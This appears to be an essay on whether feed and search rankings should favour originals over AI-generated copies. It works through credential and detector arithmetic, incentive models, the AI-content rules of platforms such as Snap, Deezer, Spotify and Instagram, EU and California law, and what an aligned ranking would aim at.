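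Creators already worry about false flags. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) reports that platforms' systems have labelled work by people who pride themselves on not using AI, and that some of them see the label as a "scarlet letter". The article gives no error rate, and a wrong label does not necessarily lower a work's ranking. But if a platform ranked by the same signal, wrongly labelled work would also lose reach. Human review can catch some mistakes before they affect ranking. Of the platforms covered in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, only Medium stated that people help check its detectors' findings.

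### When a missing credential counts

Credentials differ from detectors in that most items have no credential. Suppose 70 percent of candidates are originals, and 0.1 percent of copies carry a credential that appears to support them. How much a ranking system can infer from credentials then depends on what share of originals carry them.

| Originals with a credential | Chance of an original if a credential is present | Chance of an original if it is absent |
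|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 69% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 32% |

A missing credential barely changes a starting estimate of 70 percent when adoption is 5 percent, but changes it a great deal when adoption is 80 percent. A platform can therefore treat the presence of a credential as evidence early on, but its absence only once adoption is wide. Adoption was far below 5 percent in the images IPTC analysed.

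Even the early bonus is smaller than one would expect from the 99 percent figure, because an item without a credential has a 69 percent chance of being an original. λ would have to exceed 0.13 for a credentialed original to overcome its 0.04 deficit against an uncredentialed copy, but 0.055 would be enough if 80 percent of the candidates were copies. Credentials are therefore most valuable where most candidates are copies.

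A system can also combine signals. If 5 percent of originals have credentials, a credential multiplies the odds that an item is an original by 50, while a detector's flag divides them by 45. An item with both has a 72 percent chance of being an original, almost the same as before either signal was checked. This assumes that the two signals fail independently. They wouldn't if, for example, the same editing program both signed pictures and left traces that the detector wrongly flagged as AI.

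Even at 80 percent adoption, counting a missing signature against a photograph would hurt people with cheap or old phones and witnesses who want to stay anonymous. With λ at 0.05, their unsigned photographs would score 0.034 lower than signed ones of the same quality.

The platform could estimate adoption of signing separately for each type of phone, but copiers would then claim to use old phones, and an anonymous witness may not want to reveal the device. It would be safer to count a missing signature against an account only if that account normally signs its work. For example, if a news agency has signed every photograph for a year, an unsigned photograph from it deserves a closer look.

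### What creators do once a signal pays

These calculations treat the signal's error rates as fixed, but people will try to change them once a signal affects their reach. Suppose 5 percent of originals have credentials, and copiers learn that saving a picture in certain software adds one. If the share of copies with a credential rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, a picture with a credential has a 92 percent chance of being an original. If the share reaches 5 percent, the chance falls to 70 percent, the same as for a picture without a credential.

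Detectors lose value similarly. If copiers edit their text until the example detector catches only half of it, the original wins 49 percent of pairs instead of 88 percent. In *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) prove that, in their model, the features a detector uses become more common when people get access to AI and less common once a detector penalises them. They found the same rise and fall in word frequencies in scientific abstracts.

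In the model, people choose how much of a task to give to AI and how much to edit the result before publishing it. Penalising detected AI use can lead some of them to use more AI. One example is a writer whose own prose contains enough stock phrases for a detector to flag it. The table uses invented numbers to show the quality of each article the writer could publish, minus the effort of editing it.

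| | Left as it is | Stock phrases removed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 10 | 11 − 4 = 7 |
| Drafted with AI | 9 | 13 − 5 = 8 |

A rule meant to protect human writing can lead a human writer to use AI. Without a detector, the writer's best choice is to write by hand, for a payoff of 10. If the detector flags both the handwritten version and the AI draft when they are unedited, and a flag lowers the payoff by more than 2, the best choice is to edit an AI draft, for a payoff of 8. The writer has to remove stock phrases from either version to avoid a flag, and doing so also fixes the AI draft's main weakness.

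Here the article's quality rises from 10 to 13, although the writer is worse off. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that quality can also fall. Someone who writes better with AI may stop using it to avoid being flagged, and so lose its help with parts of the work the detector doesn't check. The model doesn't estimate how many people would react each way.

*Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer creators on a real art platform evaded the AI label after the platform began requiring them to disclose AI use. But evasion rebounded after the platform started labelling works automatically from their metadata, apparently because creators learned how the predictable checks worked. Unlabelled works also gained engagement and sales, presumably because buyers took the absence of a label as a sign of human work. Hiding AI use therefore became both easier and more rewarding.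 The study compares behaviour before and after each change, so other events at the same time could have contributed.

A secret or frequently changed rule would be harder to evade, but honest creators would also find it harder to follow. Another response is to use signals that are hard to fake. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) proposes a score called Provenance Density, which rewards claims supported by reputable and relevant sources. It cubes each source's relevance, so a source that is half as relevant counts for an eighth as much, and padding an article with loosely related citations raises the score very little. The score also falls if repeated outputs from a model contradict one another. It might work against invented articles, but someone who copies an article gets its claims and sources without doing the research, so a faithful copy would probably score about as well as the original.

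Penalising only non-disclosure gives creators a reason to disclose AI use if the penalty is large enough. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* models the choice. Suppose AI-generated content is as good as human work, and an item earns 1 if viewers don't know that it is AI-generated. With a label, it earns 0.5. If the platform exposes a creator who concealed AI use, the item earns only 0.4, because viewers trust that creator less. With a detector that is right 60 percent of the time, concealment earns 0.64 on average, so the penalty for being caught has to exceed 0.23 for disclosure to be the better choice. With a detector that is right 90 percent of the time, concealment earns 0.46 on average, and creators disclose without any penalty.

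A platform that maximises profit may not want that outcome. In this model, the most profitable penalty is high when AI-generated content is poor and zero when it is very good. Once the content is good enough, a more accurate detector lowers the platform's profit, because viewers engage less with items they know to be AI-generated. The model also assumes that creators can clear wrongly flagged human work through a free appeal that always succeeds. Real appeals take time, and a news photograph may lose its audience before anyone reviews it.

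In *Designing Detection Algorithms for AI-Generated Content*, Chen, Ke and Shin (2025) focus on what viewers infer from labels. In their model, a platform chooses the threshold at which its detector labels an item as AI-generated. Lowering the threshold lets less AI content pass as human but wrongly labels more human work, which discourages good creators.

The outcome changes in jumps as the threshold moves. While the threshold is low, viewers trust items labelled as human and still engage with some labelled as AI. Beyond a certain point, that trust breaks down, more creators turn to AI, and engagement collapses. According to Chaimanowong, the most accurate detector doesn't necessarily give the platform its best outcome. A platform that raised its threshold in small steps to protect creators from false labels might see little change until engagement collapsed. The model concerns visible labels,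 so it doesn't directly show what would happen if the same signal affected only ranking.

### Provenance in working rankers

Few published experiments add provenance to a ranker and report the drawbacks, and the closest ones don't compare generated copies with their originals. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the query by a reliability value for its source type. On a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the average number of correct results in the top five from 2.4 to 3.6. In the running example, multiplication would put the original first if the copy's multiplier were less than 95 percent of the original's. But the test depended on metadata that identified unreliable sources, and operators of copying sites have every reason to make their metadata look respectable.

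*Utility Under Attack* (2026) shows how much the weights matter in a system that ranks an AI agent's stored notes by a weighted sum of similarity, trust and other factors. Trust ranges from 0 for untrusted channels to 1 for the system itself, with 0.5 for unknown channels and 0.7 for internal ones. The weights determine how large a gap in similarity higher trust can offset. For a trust difference of 0.2 to offset a similarity gap of 0.04, the weight on trust must be more than 0.2 times the weight on similarity. In the released product, the trust feature was on by default, but its weight was too small to have any effect. A platform's statement that provenance affects its ranking therefore means little unless the platform also discloses the weight.

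*TriShieldRAG* (2026) does the opposite, giving provenance the largest weight and relevance the smallest. Its reasoning is that attackers write documents specifically to score well on relevance, which makes relevance the least trustworthy signal. Similarly, if someone built a copy to rank, its 0.82 may partly measure optimisation. With these weights, the system never drops a document tagged "clean", whatever its other scores, even if an attacker forged the tag. The experiments also relied on tags that already identified the poisoned sources, and identifying those sources is what platforms find hardest.

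*Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) comes closer to measuring a trade-off. It varied the weight on credibility from almost nothing to a level that ignored the original ranking, and averaged the results over 500 generated feeds for each year of data. The resulting curve shows how much the original score falls with each gain in credibility, which a platform would need to know to choose λ. The re-ranking method doesn't use the original scores, so it does somewhat worse than the theoretical best. An outside company that re-ranked a platform's feed might have the same limitation. Credibility also differs from originality, since a copy of a credible report may be just as credible.

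Yu and colleagues recommend ranking by relevance, factual accuracy and provenance together, but they didn't test it. A platform could do so with methods it already uses for other purposes. For example, Pinterest has a system that gives more exposure to content that few people have seen. *PinEqualizer* (2026) evaluates that system by counting the positive engagement this content receives instead of its views, so showing people things they ignore doesn't improve the result. The same experiment also measures any loss in users' overall engagement. In a test on originals, the count would still miss the preferences of viewers who can't tell which version is real.

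The experiment would also have to run for a long time. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a video platform slightly raised the scores of videos reminding people to sleep, late at night and for some users only. The boost ended once a user received one such video, but its effects on the mix of videos in these users' feeds and on their overall engagement lasted, because the system kept learning from their behaviour. A bonus for originals could likewise change the predicted engagement the platform adds it to, so the 0.78 and 0.82 the platform used to derive λ might no longer hold a few months later.

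## The rules platforms apply to generated content

Most platforms that act on AI-generated content change whether it can be recommended and leave its ranking score unchanged. This saves them from choosing a weight, but it makes each decision all-or-nothing. An item just below the detection threshold competes on equal terms, while one just above it gets no recommendations.

The rules differ most in what triggers them.

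| Where | Trigger | How the platform finds it | Effect | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat's Spotlight | Video made wholly with AI | Not disclosed | No recommendations | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Deezer | Track made wholly with AI | Its own audio detector | Label, no recommendations | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Spotify | Artist who appears as a photorealistic AI-generated person | Artist's disclosure or Spotify's review | Badge, no recommendations by default | Yes |
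| Instagram profiles | AI-generated person without a label | Not disclosed | No recommendations | Yes |
| Instagram and Facebook posts | Realistic AI image, video or audio without a label | Signals in the file and other detection | No recommendations until labelled | Yes |
| TikTok | AI-generated video | Makers' labels, detection models, credentials, watermarks | Users can ask for more or less | Not mentioned in the announcement |
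| Pinterest | AI-generated or AI-modified image | Metadata and classifiers | Users can ask for less | Yes |

### Excluding generated work

In July 2026 Snap stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos on Spotlight, Snapchat's feed of short public videos. Snap promises in *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* that videos edited with Snapchat's own AI tools will stay eligible and carry an indicator. It didn't explain how it treats videos edited with other companies' tools, or how much editing makes a video "wholly" generated. For example, a video of a real street in which everything except the people has been replaced might or might not count as wholly generated.

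The rule would stop Spotlight from recommending a generated imitation of a creator's clip, without Snap having to work out which version came first. It would also exclude original work by an animator who openly uses AI. Snap concedes that "no detection system is perfect".

The music service Deezer has had a similar rule since 2025. It keeps wholly AI-generated tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, but they still appear in search results with a label. Its detector recognises music from the most widely used generators, such as Suno and Udio. The company says the detector is also getting better at recognising music from generators it has no examples of (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

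Deezer had excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations by August 2026. Deezer (2026) put the number for 2025 at 13.4 million, which leaves about 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or 118,000 a day. Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day in October, so it has probably been flagging older uploads too. The announcement does not include an error rate. If one flag in a thousand were wrong, 42,000 genuine recordings would have been excluded.

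A wrong flag may also do more harm than it did at first. In July, Deezer announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). A song that Deezer never recommends is more likely to go unplayed, and so to be deleted.

Spotify's rule depends on who the artist appears to be. In August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artists whose name and pictures present a photorealistic person who doesn't exist. Spotify leaves their music out of recommendations unless a listener shows deliberate interest, for example by following the artist. The Velvet Sundown prompted much of the debate, according to Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI generated* (2026). It was a fake band whose streams took off in 2025 and whose creators distributed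 AI-generated photos of the imaginary musicians.

Spotify's badge doesn't depend on how an artist makes songs, despite Fortune's headline. *AI Persona Badging* explains that an artist with the badge may release entirely human-made music. Someone who generates every song but uses a real photograph of themselves gets no badge. Spotify chose this rule because artists use AI in many different ways, while it can usually determine whether a person exists. That makes the rule easier to apply consistently, but a musician who wants to stay anonymous may risk getting the badge by using a realistic portrait instead of a cartoon.

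Spotify labels AI personas with a badge, relying on artists' disclosures and its own reviews. The reviews start with artists whose audiences exceed a certain size. This keeps the number of profiles small enough to check carefully, but a new fake persona can collect recommendations until it is popular enough for a review. When Spotify applies the badge itself, it uses the wording "Likely AI Persona" and notifies the artist, who can appeal. Artists who disclose get the badge without "Likely" and have to contact Spotify to remove it.

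Both versions have the same effect on recommendations, so an artist who discloses immediately loses reach and gains only a more favorable badge. An artist below the review threshold therefore has a strong reason not to disclose.

### What Deezer's streaming figures show

By October 2026 AI-generated tracks made up more than half of the music delivered to Deezer on peak days, but only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Deezer measured the share of streams after it had stopped recommending the tracks, so the figure partly reflects its own rule and is not a reliable measure of demand for this music.

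Suppose half of all streams on a service start from recommendations or editors' playlists, and AI-generated tracks account for 2 percent of all streams. If the service excludes those tracks from recommendations and editors' playlists, they must make up 4 percent of the remaining streams. If it allowed them in and they did equally well there, their overall share would double to 4 percent. They might also do much better or much worse there, and we can't tell which from the 2 percent figure. Even the remaining streams are an imperfect measure of choice, because people often search for music that they first heard through a recommendation.

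Fraud inflates AI-generated tracks' share of streams. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically played by software to collect royalties. If that rate still held, people listening to AI-generated tracks would account for as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. Deezer doesn't pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent.

The comparison with uploads is also unfair to AI-generated music. Streams include plays of famous songs from past decades, whereas the upload figure covers a single day. A fairer test would compare new AI-generated tracks with new tracks by unknown human artists, most of which probably attract few listeners too.

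Evidence from other services suggests wider exposure. Deezer's chief executive says 43 percent of people who switch to Deezer already have AI-generated tracks in their playlists, according to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*. A single track is enough to count, and the listener may not know it is there, so this figure doesn't measure preference either.

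Deezer also commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 people in eight countries. Among streaming users, 45 percent wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, and 80 percent wanted clear labels. The survey's most quoted result is that 97 percent of people couldn't tell AI-generated music from human-made music in a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. If passing meant judging all three songs correctly, guessing at random would have given a 12.5 percent pass rate, but only 3 percent of participants passed. Participants as a group must have been consistently wrong about at least one of the songs, so the result may reflect those three songs more than AI-generated music in general.

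To find out what listeners would choose, Deezer could make labelled AI-generated tracks eligible for recommendation to a random group of users, then compare how often those users skip or save them with how often they skip or save new human-made tracks. It has not published such a test.

### Penalising concealment

Instagram allows and recommends realistic AI-generated content if the people who post it label it. In May 2026 it introduced an optional "AI creator" label and said that using it would not affect distribution, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. On 31 August it replaced that label with "AI-generated profile", for accounts that feature an AI-generated person, and warned that it might limit the reach of such accounts if they didn't use the new label. People who use AI tools but appear as themselves don't need it.

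Engadget's *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* (2026) noted that this policy left other kinds of low-quality AI content alone. On 2 December, Meta extended the approach to individual posts on Instagram and Facebook. Creators must now label photorealistic images and videos, and realistic audio, that people could mistake for real recordings. Meta's earlier guidance required labels for realistic video and audio but not for images, so the flood picture posted as a photograph needed no label until this change.

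When Meta detects a post that lacks a required label, it notifies the creator and stops recommending the post. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule can lose recommendations altogether. *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that minor AI edits and obviously stylised work, such as cartoons, are exempt. Instagram relies on creators' disclosures and signals in the files to find posts that need labels, and it now warns people before they publish a file that contains such signals. It admits that its detection misses some posts.

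The maker can get the post recommended again by adding the label or asking for a review. Meta says the label itself doesn't reduce a post's visibility, so honest makers have much less reason to hide AI use than they do under Spotify's rule. They could still lose reach if viewers engage less with labelled posts.

A photographer whose genuine picture Instagram flags by mistake can ask for a review and wait, or falsely label the picture as AI and become eligible again. For a news photograph that will be out of date tomorrow, the false label may make more commercial sense. Each photographer who chose it would make Instagram's labels less accurate, and the mistaken flag would never appear in the statistics on appeals.

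In *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, Hutchinson (2026) expects that wider enforcement could produce more false positives, and Instagram itself says its systems "may not always get this right". In *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré (2026) doubts that Meta will enforce the rule effectively, because so much AI-generated material already fills its platforms, including fake veterans and faith healers.

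Even perfect enforcement would not help a photographer whose picture someone imitates with AI, because a labelled imitation can still rank first. YouTube's change to Shorts addresses copying, but only re-uploads.

### Letting users decide

TikTok and Pinterest let users adjust how much AI-generated content they see, so each user in effect chooses how much weight provenance gets in their own feed.

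TikTok announced its control in November 2025 in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025). The control is on the same settings page as those for topics such as dance and sport. Users can ask for more or fewer AI-generated videos, but TikTok says the setting isn't meant to remove them entirely. In March 2026, TikTok (2026) still described the control as a test.

TikTok identifies AI-generated videos using creators' labels, its own detection models, content credentials and watermarks. It had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos when it announced that it would soon start adding an invisible watermark, which only TikTok can read, to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads that arrive with content credentials.

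On 16 October 2025, Pinterest began letting users ask to see fewer AI-generated images in four categories (beauty, art, fashion and home decor), according to PPC Land's *Pinterest introduces new controls for AI generated content in feeds*. Pinterest reads image metadata and uses classifiers to look for AI content "even when it's not obvious", as Neowin's *Pinterest's new AI tool allows users to tune down AI-generated content* puts it. Creators can appeal a wrong label through the help centre, according to *Too Much AI on Pinterest?*, a guide from the marketing software company Metricool. *Pinterest Gives Parents a Say in How Much AI Content Teens See* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Pinterest added a setting that lets parents control AI-generated content in teenagers' recommendations.

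Deezer promised in October to introduce a stricter switch before the end of 2026. Listeners who turn it on will no longer find AI-generated tracks or albums, or "the related artists", in search results. Deezer didn't say whether a musician with one AI-generated track among fifty human-made ones counts as a related artist. If so, the switch would hide far more than AI-generated music.

User controls reduce the effect of wrong labels, because a mislabelled picture loses reach only among people who chose to see less AI content. But for an illustrator who works by hand, those people may be the most valuable audience. The controls also help only people who find and change them. A new user who doesn't know that a video is AI-generated has no reason to look for the setting.

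TikTok's control for AI-generated content would have many videos to filter. Southern (2026) reports in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* that the video software company Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classified 59 percent of the videos in its feed as "AI slop", about three times the share on YouTube. Kapwing did not test the control, so the count can't show whether turning the setting down works. In July TikTok also said it would test ways to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine, Southern (2026) reports in *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*. Like Google's work on clusters of channels, this approach looks at who is posting instead of judging each video alone.

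### Results that platforms have not published

In their announcements, none of these companies reports how its rule changed the reach of human-made work, how many makers complained, or how often the rule wrongly demoted an original. Snap says the number of people posting to Spotlight rose by more than 120 percent in a year, but that growth came before the rule. Deezer reports how many tracks it excluded and TikTok reports how many videos it labelled, but these figures measure the scale of the effort, not its accuracy. Some results of Instagram's latest rule could not exist yet because the rule is only days old, but Deezer's exclusion is well into its second year.

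Meta reported in *Labeling AI Content* (2025) that in 29 days of October 2024, Instagram users saw an "AI info" label more than a trillion times and clicked on one, or took a similar action, more than 60 million times. That is about one action per 17,000 views. The low rate doesn't prove that people ignore the labels, since they may read one without clicking on it. Meta didn't report whether labelled posts got fewer likes, or how many labels were wrong.

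Figures on appeals would help show how often platforms flag posts wrongly, but they would give only a minimum. Suppose a platform flags 1,000 posts, 50 creators appeal and 40 of them win. At least 4 percent of the flags were wrong. The true rate could be far higher, because many of the other 950 creators may have missed the notification or decided an appeal wasn't worth the trouble. To measure wrongful demotion, a platform would have to check a random sample of flagged posts, including ones whose creators never appealed.

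People who make AI content may also learn to avoid detection, as they did on the art platform that Du and colleagues studied. Instagram warns users before they publish a file that contains AI signals, which could help them avoid detection by giving them a chance to remove those signals.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, EU and California law require AI companies to mark generated content, and EU law requires platforms to explain their rankings. None of these laws requires a platform to rank an original above a generated copy.

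Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video those systems generate in a form that software can detect. The duty doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing or that don't substantially change what the user put in. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give companies until 2 December to comply for systems already on the market before August.

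The Act also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. It defines deepfakes as images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Those who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must make the same disclosure, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A site that uses AI to rewrite news reports could therefore avoid disclosure by having an editor check the articles and taking responsibility for them.

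The disclosure duties also exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. An ordinary user who posts an AI-generated picture of a flood as a real photograph probably breaks Instagram's rule but not Article 50. The article also does not require platforms to label a picture merely because they host it.

The accompanying voluntary code of practice describes how AI companies can meet their marking duty, mainly by combining signed metadata with watermarks, and how publishers can label deepfakes and text. A company that doesn't sign the code must still comply with Article 50 and show in some other way that its methods are good enough. For ranking systems, the main benefit of these rules is that more generated items will carry a mark.

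The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Article 27 requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, explain which criteria matter most and why, and describe any options users have to change them. If AI use decides whether a video can be recommended at all, it is almost certainly a main parameter. But the article doesn't require platforms to disclose exact weights, and a platform that ignores provenance can comply by accurately describing the criteria it does use.

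Makers get more protection when a platform demotes an item for breaking its rules. Article 17 requires the platform to provide a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. Article 20 gives users of most platforms a free complaints process in which software alone can't make the decision. These articles seem to cover Instagram's penalty for missing labels. They less clearly cover Snap's exclusion, because an openly AI-generated video may break no rule and just not qualify for recommendation. A platform could argue that this is an ordinary ranking choice, and that it owes the maker only the general explanation under Article 27.

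The DSA also requires yearly reports on content moderation, including indicators of the automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. It doesn't clearly require a separate figure for AI detection, so a platform may be able to report those errors only as part of a much larger total.

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act come closest to a legal duty to rank by provenance. They require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections. The listed measures include adapting recommender systems and prominently marking deepfakes. A regulator could conceivably find that a platform had to demote deceptive fakes to reduce such a risk. That would still fall well short of a general duty to prefer originals, because a faithful rewrite of a news report doesn't pose that kind of risk.

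California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after the legislature postponed it from January. Companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio those generators produce, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The Act doesn't cover text, so it doesn't apply to copied articles.

From 1 January 2027, large social networks, file-sharing services and search engines must also check files for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, let users inspect it, and not knowingly remove it. Cameras and phones first made for sale from 2028 must let users record such data when they take a picture. The ban on removal could preserve many of the content credentials that platforms now delete when they compress files. Search engines will have to show users that a photograph carries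 a camera's credential, but they may still rank the photograph below an imitation.

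## Whether a well-aligned ranking needs an authenticity term

The law lets platforms rank a generated copy above its original, so they mostly decide for themselves whether to use an authenticity term. A platform that cared only about engagement would have little reason to add one. What should a platform do if it wants its ranking to serve people well?

### What an aligned ranking aims at

*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) borrows its definition of alignment from AI safety research: a system is aligned if its behaviour matches the values of whoever it acts for. A feed acts mainly for its users. But Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, also consider the people who make the content, the platform and people who never use it. A ranking that pleased every reader but put reporters out of work would do badly by that standard.

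People's values also differ from their clicks. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) traces to welfare economics the question of whether a system should optimise for what people choose or for what makes them better off. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests judging a series of interactions, τ, by how far the person still supports it later:

J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T)

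Here θ_T is the person's preferences at time T, and D is how strongly they endorse what happened. An evening of videos might score well at midnight but badly the next morning.

Giving users time to reflect isn't enough where provenance is concerned. Someone who shared the generated flood picture and never learned it was generated would still endorse it a year later. An aligned ranking is therefore one that its users would endorse if they knew what the items were and how the ranking affected other people.

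Researchers disagree about how to build a well-aligned ranking, though most of them don't have generated copies in mind. Some want a separate score for each thing that matters. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, most of which give substantial weight to measures of quality. The paper counts scores for "scraped" and "unoriginal" content among these measures, so provenance terms are older than the current wave of AI content. Yu and colleagues want search engines to optimise relevance, factuality and provenance jointly.

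*What are you optimizing for?* instead looks for ways to learn complex values directly from the people affected, without a classifier for each value. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) is a partial example. It re-ranked people's Twitter feeds by how well the values expressed in each post matched the values they had chosen. Users could tell the re-ranked feed from their usual one, though less reliably when they combined values in complicated ways. A faithful copy expresses the same values as its original, so this method would have no basis for ranking one above the other.

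### The argument for a separate term

The case for an authenticity term can be set out in five steps.

1. People care where some of the things they see come from.
2. They often can't tell by looking.
3. A ranking system that learns from their behaviour therefore can't learn this preference.
4. Originals cost more to make than copies, and copies take some of their reward.
5. So without a term for provenance, people will see fewer originals, and makers will produce fewer, than people would want on reflection.

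This reasoning combines two separate arguments. Deceiving people with a generated flood picture would be wrong even if no photographer lost income, and rewriting news reports could put reporters out of work even if readers didn't care who wrote what they read.

The arguments also need different evidence: whether an item is what it is presented as for deception, and which version came first for lost income. A platform should keep these as two separately weighted terms, because the flood picture can deceive people without having an original, and an honestly labelled copy can reduce the original creator's income without deceiving anyone.

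People vary in how much they care about origin. Some buyers chose images labelled as AI-generated, while some Deezer listeners wanted a filter. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study took "human with AI assistance" to mean human ideas that AI had polished, which may be why they treated comments with that label much like human ones.

Copies were taking rewards from originals before generative AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook found in 2019 that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages for groups such as African Americans and Christians. Their main tactic was to copy content that had already attracted high engagement.

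Even if all five steps hold, they show only that ranking by behaviour is inadequate. Adding an authenticity term is the right response only if no other remedy works equally well.

### Better surveys and longer tests

One alternative is to measure more carefully what people want. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already asked users about individual items and trained models to predict their answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content using predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. Surveys can therefore reveal some problems that clicks miss.

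Predictions of people's answers can't detect a deception that the people answering haven't noticed. The predictions are also rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means the model explained about 4 percent of the variation. That is unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish a photograph from a close imitation.

A platform could tell people where an item came from before asking whether they wanted more like it. Their answers would capture the missing preference about provenance, and would be better than guesswork for setting λ, the extra value of showing an original. But to apply those answers to new items, the ranking model would still need provenance signals to identify which were generated or copied, whether or not engineers called those signals a separate term.

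Longer tests have a better record than two-week tests, which would have led Facebook to drop some quality scores from its ranking and YouTube to stop demoting videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. When Facebook removed the scores for one group of users, their feeds showed about 0.4 percent more items after a month, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube's watch time was down 0.5 percent three weeks after the demotion began, but within three months it had recovered and grown.

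These results are better evidence for using explicit terms than for doing without them. In both cases, engineers had already built a score for the quality they cared about, without using a long-term measure to decide what to build. The long test then showed that the score was worth having.

The usual long-term measure is also a proxy. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that recommender systems mostly define long-term value as retention or sustained engagement, and that optimising for well-being is still an open problem. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. By a standard calculation, a platform would need about 157,000 survey answers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.01 standard deviations. It could easily run a good provenance rule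 for months and see no improvement in its satisfaction surveys.

### When the copy serves the reader better

A copy can be clearer or more accurate than its original. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, the synthetic pages gave the correct answer more often than the pages they drew on. We would need a reason to rank an original above a better copy, because doing so gives the reader a worse page to help someone else.

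The answer depends on what readers would lose later. In the earlier example, a copy of a news report scored 0.82 and the original 0.78, so putting the copy first gives each reader 0.04 more today. Suppose that losing this audience reduces the chance of the reporter's next story by q. Suppose also that the story would be worth v to each of the same number of readers, compared with what they would otherwise read. The original should come first if

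qv > 0.04

If nobody else would have reported the next story, v might be 0.78, and the original should come first if q exceeds about 5 percent. If a nearly identical report would have appeared anyway, v might be 0.02, and the copy should come first even if the reporter is certain to quit. The part of λ that protects makers is therefore qv, which is large only for work that is both vulnerable to copying and hard to replace.

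The available evidence doesn't give a value for q. Illustrators' uploads on Pixiv fell after AI images arrived across the whole site, so the decline doesn't measure the effect of losing one audience to one copy. A copy that would ruin a site dependent on search might barely affect a news publisher with subscribers.

Some derivative works also reach people the original couldn't. Readers of a translation usually can't read the original report, so the translation draws few readers away from it and q is close to zero. Demoting the translation would greatly harm its readers and barely help the reporter.

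### Paying makers instead

When the platform knows the source, paying the reporter can be better than demoting the copy. The platform could show the clearer copy, give the reader the extra 0.04, and compensate the reporter for the lost audience. Ranking the original first gives every reader a slightly worse result, including readers who would be happy to leave the reporter's income to the platform.

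Chaimanowong's bonus for high-earning items goes further because it needs no evidence of origin. In one simulation of a platform where everything had appeared to be AI-generated, the bonus brought back original work, especially for viewers with unusual tastes. But it would stop working if people could freely copy whatever earns most.

Paying the true source requires the same evidence linking a copy to its original as a ranking rule does. Some mistakes are easier to fix with payments, since a platform can correct a payment the next month but can't restore the audience a news photograph lost. Licensing works similarly, but only if both sides agree on whose work it is. Copyright helps less with rewrites because it generally protects a report's wording, not its facts.

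None of these schemes addresses deception. Paying photographers would not stop people from believing the flood picture. Payment can replace much of the ranking term that rewards an item for being first, but not the term that rewards it for being what it is presented as.

### Who decides what counts as authentic

An authenticity term gives power to whoever issues credentials, runs the detectors or keeps the list of reputable sites. It also burdens people who write with AI help, and this second objection should affect the design most.

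Yu and colleagues suggest filters that would flag very fluent pages with few attributions before they enter a search index. An eyewitness who polished an account with AI might produce such a page, since the witness is the source and has nobody to cite. The filter would flag that account before any ranking system could assess its value.

The Provenance Density score in *Beyond "Made with AI"* does not penalise AI use as such, but it has a similar weakness. A claim scores higher when text from reputable sites contains the same capitalised words, and the first report of an event may have no matches yet. The published formula also gives every source zero for a claim with no capitalised words, such as "the lentils need to simmer for twenty minutes".

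*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a standard for declaring a page's origin, the works it derives from and the level of human oversight. The standard is a better starting point because it separates copying from AI use. A witness who used AI to help write an account could declare the assistance and list no earlier source. But a copier could falsely make the same declaration, so a ranking system would have to check it against other evidence.

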